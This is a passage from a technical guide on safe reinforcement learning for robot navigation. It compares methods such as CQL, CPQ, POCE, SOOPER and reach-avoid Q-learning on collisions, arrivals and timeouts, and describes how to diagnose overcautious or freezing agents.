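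The robots' total cost was sometimes well below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the network wrongly judging some recorded actions unusual. In the workshop version of the paper, they also compared cut-offs for how unusual an action had to be to count as unrecorded, using the 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of the scores in the data. The 75th worked best. At the 50th, half of the recorded actions would fail the test, and at the 99th nearly everything passes.

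The 0 for a forbidden action is also pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as CPQ assumes. If each step gives a reward of −1, the 0 can mislead the agent, just as an initial value of 0 that is never updated can under an action filter. A designer would then have to shift the rewards before using CPQ.

CPQ earned more reward than the combined methods while keeping within the force limit. A later comparison on tasks closer to navigation was less favourable. Guan, Shen and colleagues, in *POCE*, trained agents from recordings to steer a point or a car past hazards to a target, with a limit of 5 on the total cost of an episode. They also limited the cost of any single step, and extended the older methods with multipliers to handle it:

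| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 11.78 | 5.74 |
| CPQ with a multiplier | 12.64 | 7.44 |
| POCE | 13.06 | 4.51 |

The extended CPQ exceeded the limit in all six settings. The extra multiplier may have contributed, so these results don't test the original CPQ in isolation.

POCE uses CQL's loss for rewards and a different rule for costs. For caution, it assigns an unrecorded action the highest cost value found among several actions typical of the data. When Guan and colleagues removed this rule, reward rose slightly but the agent broke the cost limit. When they removed CQL's loss, which makes reward estimates pessimistic, reward fell sharply. They measured reward but did not count how often the agent reached the goal.

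### Arrivals in mazes and on a walking robot

The best early evidence on arrivals comes from a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze. The recordings contained no complete trip from start to goal in the harder mazes, so an agent had to join pieces of different journeys. Kumar and colleagues report these success rates in percent, with two sets of recordings per maze and four training runs for each:

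| Maze | CQL | CQL, second version | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 74.0 / 84.0 | 73.5 / 61.0 | 73.0 / 70.0 |
| Medium | 61.2 / 53.7 | 4.6 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 8.0 |
| Large | 15.8 / 14.9 | 3.2 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Kumar and Singh argue that earlier methods failed because they were too cautious. Those methods kept the agent close to the recorded behaviour everywhere, whereas CQL intervenes mainly where an unfamiliar action has a high estimated value. This was a large advance in 2020, and it shows that conservative value estimates can help the agent reach the goal more often.

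The second version has the same structure but mainly lowers the values of actions that the previous policy favoured. That change alone cut the success rate in the medium mazes from over 50% to about 5%, so results for one form of CQL may not apply to another. Even the better version failed in about 85% of attempts in the large mazes. Deductions that add up over a long route could be part of the reason, but large mazes are also harder in other ways. Kumar and Singh also warn that too much training on the same recordings can make the values too conservative or too optimistic.

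Robots now do much better with the help of a form of CQL. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AllDayNav*, first trained a large vision-based model to imitate recorded routes, then let it practise in each new building with α = 5.0. In five simulated buildings it reached 96% to 99% of its goals. A real four-legged robot improved as follows, with a limit of 300 steps per attempt:

| Place | Success before practice | Success after | Mean steps before | Mean steps after |
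|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 58% | 96% | 180 | 97 |
| Living room | 60% | 97% | 212 | 90 |
| Home | 49% | 87% | 232 | 118 |

The robot showed little sign of stalling, but this is weaker evidence about CQL than the method's name suggests, because the robot kept collecting new experience and could correct its mistakes. The loss also raises the values of actions the current policy would choose, while the original raises those of recorded actions, so it does not tie the robot to its past behavior in the same way. A separate term makes the policy imitate its own successful trips. Without that term, success in the simulated buildings fell to between 84% and 89%. Yin and colleagues did not test other values of α or remove the conservative term, so the contribution of the conservative term alone is unknown.

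They also do not report a collision rate. The robot lost 0.1 points for each collision, the same as for ten extra steps, and earned 10 for reaching the goal. An attempt counted as a success if the robot stopped in time at a view that matched its goal, even if it had hit something on the way. The real robot also carried a laser scanner for obstacle avoidance, which may have prevented collisions that the learned values would have allowed.

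## Finding out why an agent does not arrive, and restoring arrival

An agent that rarely reaches its goal may be too cautious, face a blocked route, run out of time or be stuck in a loop. Making it less cautious helps only if caution is the cause, and can otherwise add collisions. The designer can use four checks to help find the cause before changing anything.

### Step 1: Count every outcome

The designer should count arrivals, collisions and timeouts over many episodes and several training runs. An arrival should count only if the agent hit nothing on the way. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior*, tested three methods on a real robot arm that had to reach fruit behind obstacles. They ran 15 trials per method and reported avoidance and reaching separately, which leaves the number of safe arrivals uncertain:

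| Method | Avoided the obstacles | Reached the fruit | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3 | 6 | 0 to 3 |
| S²AC, a variant of SAC | 13 | 9 | 7 to 9 |
| Q-SVMPC, the new method | 14 | 12 | 11 to 12 |

At least three of SAC's six arrivals involved a collision.

An agent can also record zero collisions in a test when its true collision rate is above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no collisions in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty trials without a collision therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 collision-free trials.

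Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran exactly 30 trials per method. Two simulated four-legged robots had to carry an object through a gate 1.5 metres wide within 200 steps. Arrivals had to be free of collisions, so the timeout rate is whatever the other two rates leave:

| Method | Collisions | Arrivals | Timeouts |
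|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| HAPPO | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Equal cost limits | 6.7% | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| MACPO | 0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| New method | 0% | 100% | 0% |

MAPPO and HAPPO subtract a collision penalty from the reward, while the other three methods limit a separate cost. MACPO tied with the new method on collisions but reached the target in only two of 30 trials. Lei and colleagues explain that when the safety penalty is large or the surroundings are complex, robots "may refuse to advance toward the goal" and wander nearby instead.

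They divided the allowed cost unequally between the robots, searching for the best division during training. A robot with a looser limit can explore more and take the lead. With equal limits, 40% of trials timed out. MACPO also used the unequal division, but its robots shared one policy, so the new method's success seems to have depended on separate policies too. Poor coordination probably caused many of the timeouts, and a looser overall limit might not have fixed them.

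The gap between 6.7% and 100% arrivals is far too large to be due to chance. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence, since the new method's true collision rate could still be almost 10%. The trials also varied only the robots' starting positions, so they do not show whether a second training run would work as well.

### Step 2: Check that a safe route exists

On a known map, a path search can determine whether the shortest route to the goal fits within the step limit. If the obstacles move on known schedules, the search covers combinations of place and time and leaves out those where an obstacle is present.

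Without a map, the designer can train an agent only to minimize risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki did at the start of their search, and use its collision rate to estimate the lowest rate possible. But if waiting is safe, this agent may never move, and then the designer learns nothing about reaching the goal.

The fix is to set the risk signal to 1 for a timeout as well as for a collision, and to include the time remaining in the state. The lowest achievable value is then one minus the highest achievable probability of arriving safely. If an agent trained this way arrives in 70% of episodes and the original agent arrives in 45%, both with 2% collisions, then at least 25 percentage points of the original agent's failures were avoidable.

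The comparison works only if the second agent's collision rate is acceptable. If it arrives more often but also crashes more often, the designer has to add a collision limit and retrain the agent. A poor result is weak evidence, because the second agent may have failed to learn.

### Step 3: Vary the caution and plot the results

Next, the designer retrains the agent at several levels of caution, changes nothing else, and plots arrivals against collisions. The curve can have several shapes:

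- If arrivals rise steeply while collisions barely change, the agent was too cautious.
- If arrivals and collisions rise together, the method faces a real trade-off, though another method might do better on both.
- If arrivals stay low at every setting, caution is probably not the cause.

Cai and colleagues' simulations show what such a comparison can reveal, although they compare different methods instead of settings of one method. The tasks were to steer a point around obstacles to a goal and to reach a target with a robot arm. Their own method, Q-SVMPC, plans several short action sequences at each step, improves them using learned Q-values, and carries out the first action of the best one. SVMPC plans similarly but without learned values.

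| Method | Point: time in collision | Point: return | Arm: time in collision | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVMPC, large planning budget | 0.00% | −684.5 | 20.9% | 21.4 |
| SVMPC, small planning budget | 22.5% | −1,998.4 | 2.87% | 7.06 |
| TD-MPC | 1.17% | −219.4 | 5.23% | 61.3 |
| S²AC | 10.1% | −371.3 | 4.03% | 63.4 |
| Q-SVMPC | 5.49% | −206.6 | 2.42% | 74.9 |

On the point task, raising the collision rate from zero to 1.17% improved the return by 465, but raising it further to 5.49% added only 13. A designer would therefore need a strong reason to choose Q-SVMPC over TD-MPC on this task. S²AC collided more often than TD-MPC and had a lower return.

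On the arm task, Q-SVMPC had the least time in collision and the highest return. SVMPC with a small budget spent almost as little time in collision, but its return was less than a tenth of Q-SVMPC's. Avoiding the obstacles therefore did not require such a low return.

These collision figures are shares of time steps, not of episodes. A rate of 5% could mean that the agent was in contact throughout one episode in twenty, or that it had a brief collision in every episode. Return is also an imperfect substitute for arrivals, so a designer repeating this comparison should plot the three outcome rates.

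### Step 4: Watch the failed episodes

The way an agent fails often points to the cause:

| What the agent does | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves back and forth between the same places | The update ignores the action filter | See whether a blocked action still has the highest Q-value | Restrict the update to safe actions and include the obstacle in the state |
| Waits at the start | Compounding pessimism or too large a penalty | Offer a long route with no risk | Reduce the setting responsible |
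| Stops at one particular doorway | The risk estimate there is too high | Send the agent through many times in a simulator | Train on the new data |
| Takes a detour and runs out of time | The step limit is too short | Double the limit | Lengthen it, or reward faster travel |
| Wanders without any pattern | The agent has not learned the way | Start it one or two moves from the goal | Add distance shaping or start from a working policy |
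| Stops whenever people are near | It assumes that nobody will make room | Compare its predictions with how people react | Predict people's reactions to the robot |

The two likely causes of waiting at the start are a large collision penalty and compounding pessimism. A long route with no risk helps to tell them apart. A large penalty should not deter the agent from such a route, so if the agent does not take it, the cause is probably compounding pessimism, unless the agent learned to avoid the route after crashing there early in training.

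Doubling the step limit shows whether an agent is taking a slow detour or is stuck in a loop, and it requires no retraining. The agent will start to arrive if it was only taking a detour.

### What distance shaping can and cannot repair

Distance shaping helps an agent that has not yet reached the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the general method in 1999. The extra reward for each move is again γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ, with the correct sign, is minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 0.9, a step that cuts the distance from 5 to 4 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, while a step that raises it from 5 to 6 earns 0.9 × (−6) + 5 = −0.4. The agent therefore gets useful feedback long before it first reaches the goal, as it probably did on the six-by-six grid.

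An agent that stands still at a distance of 5 also receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 per step, but this does not make stalling more attractive. Over an endless wait, the discounted rewards add up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that walks to the goal from the same place also collects exactly 5, because each step's shaping reward cancels part of the one before and only the starting distance remains. Every policy gains the same amount, so shaping does not change which policy is best.

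The cancellation requires φ to be 0 wherever an episode ends, including after a collision. If a crash three cells from the goal keeps its φ of −3, the shaping adds a penalty for that crash and may change the best policy.

Shaping does not change which policy is best, so it cannot correct a reward that makes waiting the best choice. In the earlier corridor with a collision penalty of 2,000, crossing was worth −52.5 and waiting −10. If the agent starts five cells from the goal, shaping raises these values to −47.5 and −5, and waiting is still the better choice. Shaping also shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so it removes neither compounding pessimism nor the loop at the junction, where the agent compares those values.

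Many designers instead reward the plain drop in distance, so a step from 5 to 4 earns 1. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot and a model race car. With discounting, these rewards do not cancel. Five steps to the goal earn 4.1 when γ = 0.9, while waiting earns nothing. The plain reward can therefore make an agent set out when shaping would not, but it can also change which route is best.

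### A value that counts only safe arrivals

Reach-avoid Q-learning replaces the sum of rewards with a value that records whether the agent arrives without failing first. Hsu and colleagues use two scores for each state. The score l is negative at the goal and positive elsewhere, and the score g is positive in a failure state and negative elsewhere. Lower values are better, so the agent takes the action with the lowest Q-value. The update target is

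(1 − γ) · max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ · max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min Q(s′, a′) } }

The expression min{ l(s), min Q(s′, a′) } is negative if the agent has arrived or can still arrive later. Taking the maximum of this value and g(s) overrides it if the agent is in a failure state, so a later arrival cannot make up for a collision.

Suppose that l is −1 at the goal and 1 elsewhere, and that g is 1 at a pillar and −1 elsewhere. The goal is two moves away through the pillar or four moves away around it. With γ = 0.9, the options have these values:

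| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Drive into the pillar | 1 |
| Go around it | −0.31 |
| Wait one step, then go around | −0.18 |
| Wait forever | 1 |

The agent goes around the pillar at once. The designer does not have to balance a collision penalty against a goal reward, and endless waiting counts as a failure.

When no safe route exists, these scores give crashing and waiting forever the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer waiting. A robot among people would need a separate rule for that case.

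The discount factor can also make a safe goal look unreachable. With γ = 0.9, the value of a state n safe moves from the goal is 1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which becomes positive at seven moves, so the goal looks unreachable from there. With γ = 0.99, the value stays negative for up to 68 moves. Hsu and colleagues prove that discounting errs only on the side of caution and that the error shrinks as γ approaches 1. Their theory assumes that actions are deterministic, so it does not directly cover a robot whose moves sometimes go wrong.

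In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the safety half of this idea to a car swerving on a slippery road. They used data from more than 300 emergency manoeuvres by five professional drivers to learn a value for the worst danger still to come, counting both closeness to the obstacle and loss of stability. They then used this value as the cost in a version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier.

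In simulation, an obstacle stood 40 metres ahead and the goal was at 80 metres. The team compared three versions over ten random seeds:

| Cost based on | Multiplier | No collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future danger | PID | 100% | 100% |
| Future danger | Standard | 100% | 90% |
| Current danger | PID | 100% | 70% |

The PID multiplier responds to the size of the current violation, the violations so far and the recent trend, which should dampen the swings that a standard multiplier can cause.

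The collision column shows none of the differences between the methods. The runs that did not arrive probably did not stall, though, because the agent controlled only the steering while another controller held the speed. A run also failed if the car left the road or turned too far from its heading. A designer studying a similar task should add these failures to the usual three outcomes.

Ten seeds are too few for firm conclusions. Ten runs without a collision are still consistent with a true collision rate as high as about 26%, slightly below the 3/n approximation. If three failures were distributed at random among the 20 runs of the first and last versions, all three would fall in the last version's runs about one time in ten. The result suggests that looking ahead helps a car complete its manoeuvre, but a larger test could easily change the estimated size of the effect.

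### When surviving helps an agent reach its goal

If an agent fails to arrive mainly because it crashes, making it safer can increase arrivals. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Arrive and Survive* with contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to recognize actions that lead towards a chosen goal. The agent uses states it reached in the past as example goals.

When a fall or crash ends the episode, the usual version learns from the states before the failure but does not account for how soon the failure came. As a result, an action that takes the agent to the goal and then straight into a wall can look as good as one that lets it reach the goal and stay there.

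Safe-CRL also learns the probability that the episode is still running at a randomly chosen later step, with nearer steps more likely to be chosen. It adds the logarithm of this probability to the action's score. With γ = 0.99, the probability is 0.096 for an action followed by ten steps of survival, which lowers its score by 2.35, and 0.993 for an action followed by 500 steps, which barely changes its score. The only safety information the agent needs is whether an episode ended in failure.

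The team compared Safe-CRL with the version it extends on 12 simulated tasks, with five training runs each and a limit of 1,000 steps. These five tasks show the range of results:

| Task | Steps at the goal, before | Steps at the goal, after | Reached the goal, before | Reached the goal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.94 | 1.98 | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| Ant Goal | 277 | 684 | 87.2% | 81.0% |
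| Ant Big Maze | 122 | 371 | 62.4% | 51.8% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 | 266 | 60.9% | 78.5% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 | 474 | 30.8% | 66.7% |

Average time at the goal and average survival time rose in all 12 tasks, although the gain in Point Goal was within the variation between runs. This is good evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and progress. The humanoid robots had often fallen too early to have any chance of reaching the goal, and learning to stay upright solved both problems.

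Results were more mixed for the share of episodes that ever reached the goal, which rose in seven tasks but dropped in five, by between 4 and 11 percentage points. All five were ant tasks, where the older agent often reached the goal and then fell. Safe-CRL was clearly better for a robot that must stay at its destination, but sometimes worse for one that only has to touch the goal once.

The team also varied the weight on survival from 0.2 to 5. A higher weight generally made the agent survive longer, but its effect on time at the goal differed between tasks, so a designer would still have to plot the results for each new task.

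### Starting from behaviour that already works

An agent that starts under a strict limit may never reach the goal, and so never learn what it loses by being cautious. One remedy is to start with a loose limit, wait until the agent arrives reliably, and then tighten the limit in small steps. If arrivals drop sharply after a step, the designer can return to the previous limit and tighten more slowly. If they drop again at the same point, the stricter limit may be impossible to meet, and the check for a safe route is worth repeating.

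The early stages will involve collisions, so they should be run in a simulator. Gradual tightening also cannot help a method that uses a single weight for risk, because such a method would skip the detour in the earlier three-way choice whether the weight was raised or lowered.

Another remedy is to start from a policy that is already safe, even if it is slow. Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as the safe one could still take over in time to keep the total cost within a limit. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then handing over to the safe policy. Suppose the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 2. If the estimate is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the new policy may act. If the estimate is 3.5, the total is 5.5 and the safe policy takes over.

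The new policy trains in a learned model of the environment. Whenever the safe policy would take over, the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover if it can do better alone. In a test without these endings, the agent kept relying on the safe policy and did not reach the best safe performance. A takeover count that never falls is therefore a warning sign that the agent has not learned from the takeovers.

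The choice of fallback also matters. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and compared a fallback that knew the original task with one that simply braked. With braking, the robot stayed within its cost limit but learned more slowly. Two versions that trained the new policy from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. If the fallback still heads for the goal, the robot can arrive slowly in cases where it would otherwise have stopped.

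SOOPER stayed within its cost limit on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the safe starting policy had trained on. On a real model race car that had to get past three tyres, it roughly doubled the starting policy's reward over five training runs without exceeding the limit. The safety guarantee holds only if the starting policy is safe in the real environment. It also covers only the expected total cost, so the car may still touch an obstacle.

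The team tested different amounts of pessimism in the cost estimate on a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted area. More pessimism made the agent keep to the limit more consistently and reduced performance only slightly. This suggests that the exact amount of pessimism matters less when the agent has a good fallback. But the task has no distant goal, so it cannot show whether a pessimistic agent would hand over too early on a long journey.

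An agent that avoids a route only because it knows too little about it can also ask for help. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an idealized agent that considers many possible models of the world and plans for the worst of them. Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe.

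Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. If the agent is pessimistic enough, there is also a high probability that it avoids causing kinds of events that have never happened before. Their method is a theoretical ideal, and they give no practical algorithm for a powerful version of it.

The mentor would walk a robot through an unfamiliar corridor, and the robot would learn from the trip that the corridor is safe. The mentor has to choose that route at least once, since the proof does not guarantee that the agent will discover something better. A demonstration would not help an agent that uses the β rule, because its pessimism is fixed and practice does not reduce it.

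### The freezing robot

A robot in a crowd can stop even when its reward, filter and risk threshold are all reasonable. Trautman and Krause named this the "freezing robot" problem in 2010. Once a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner predicts a collision on every path forward, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. People cross the same crowd easily because they make room for one another.

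Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor, leaving a gap of 40 centimetres, and the robot needs 60. If the robot predicts that both will keep walking straight, every path ahead appears to lead to a collision. But each person would probably move over by 10 centimetres.

Making the robot less cautious is a poor remedy here. If it predicts a 90% chance of collision on every path, raising its risk threshold from 5% to 50% still leaves it stopped. A threshold above 90% would get it moving, but the robot would then also drive at people who have not seen it or cannot move aside.

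More accurate forecasts of each person's path do not solve the problem by themselves either. Trautman and Krause argued that the robot would freeze even with little uncertainty in these forecasts, because they left out the effect of its own movement on people. Their model predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, so it can find paths on which everyone gives way a little. On recordings of pedestrians outside a building, it chose paths about as good as or better than those the people had taken.

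A learning agent can acquire the same false assumption from its simulator. If the simulated pedestrians never step aside, the agent correctly learns that dense crowds are impassable in the simulator, and no change to its penalty or threshold will make its Q-values right for real people. The simulated pedestrians need to react as real people do. If they give way too readily, the agent may learn to push through crowds, so the designer should check their reactions against recordings before trusting either the arrival rate or the collision rate.
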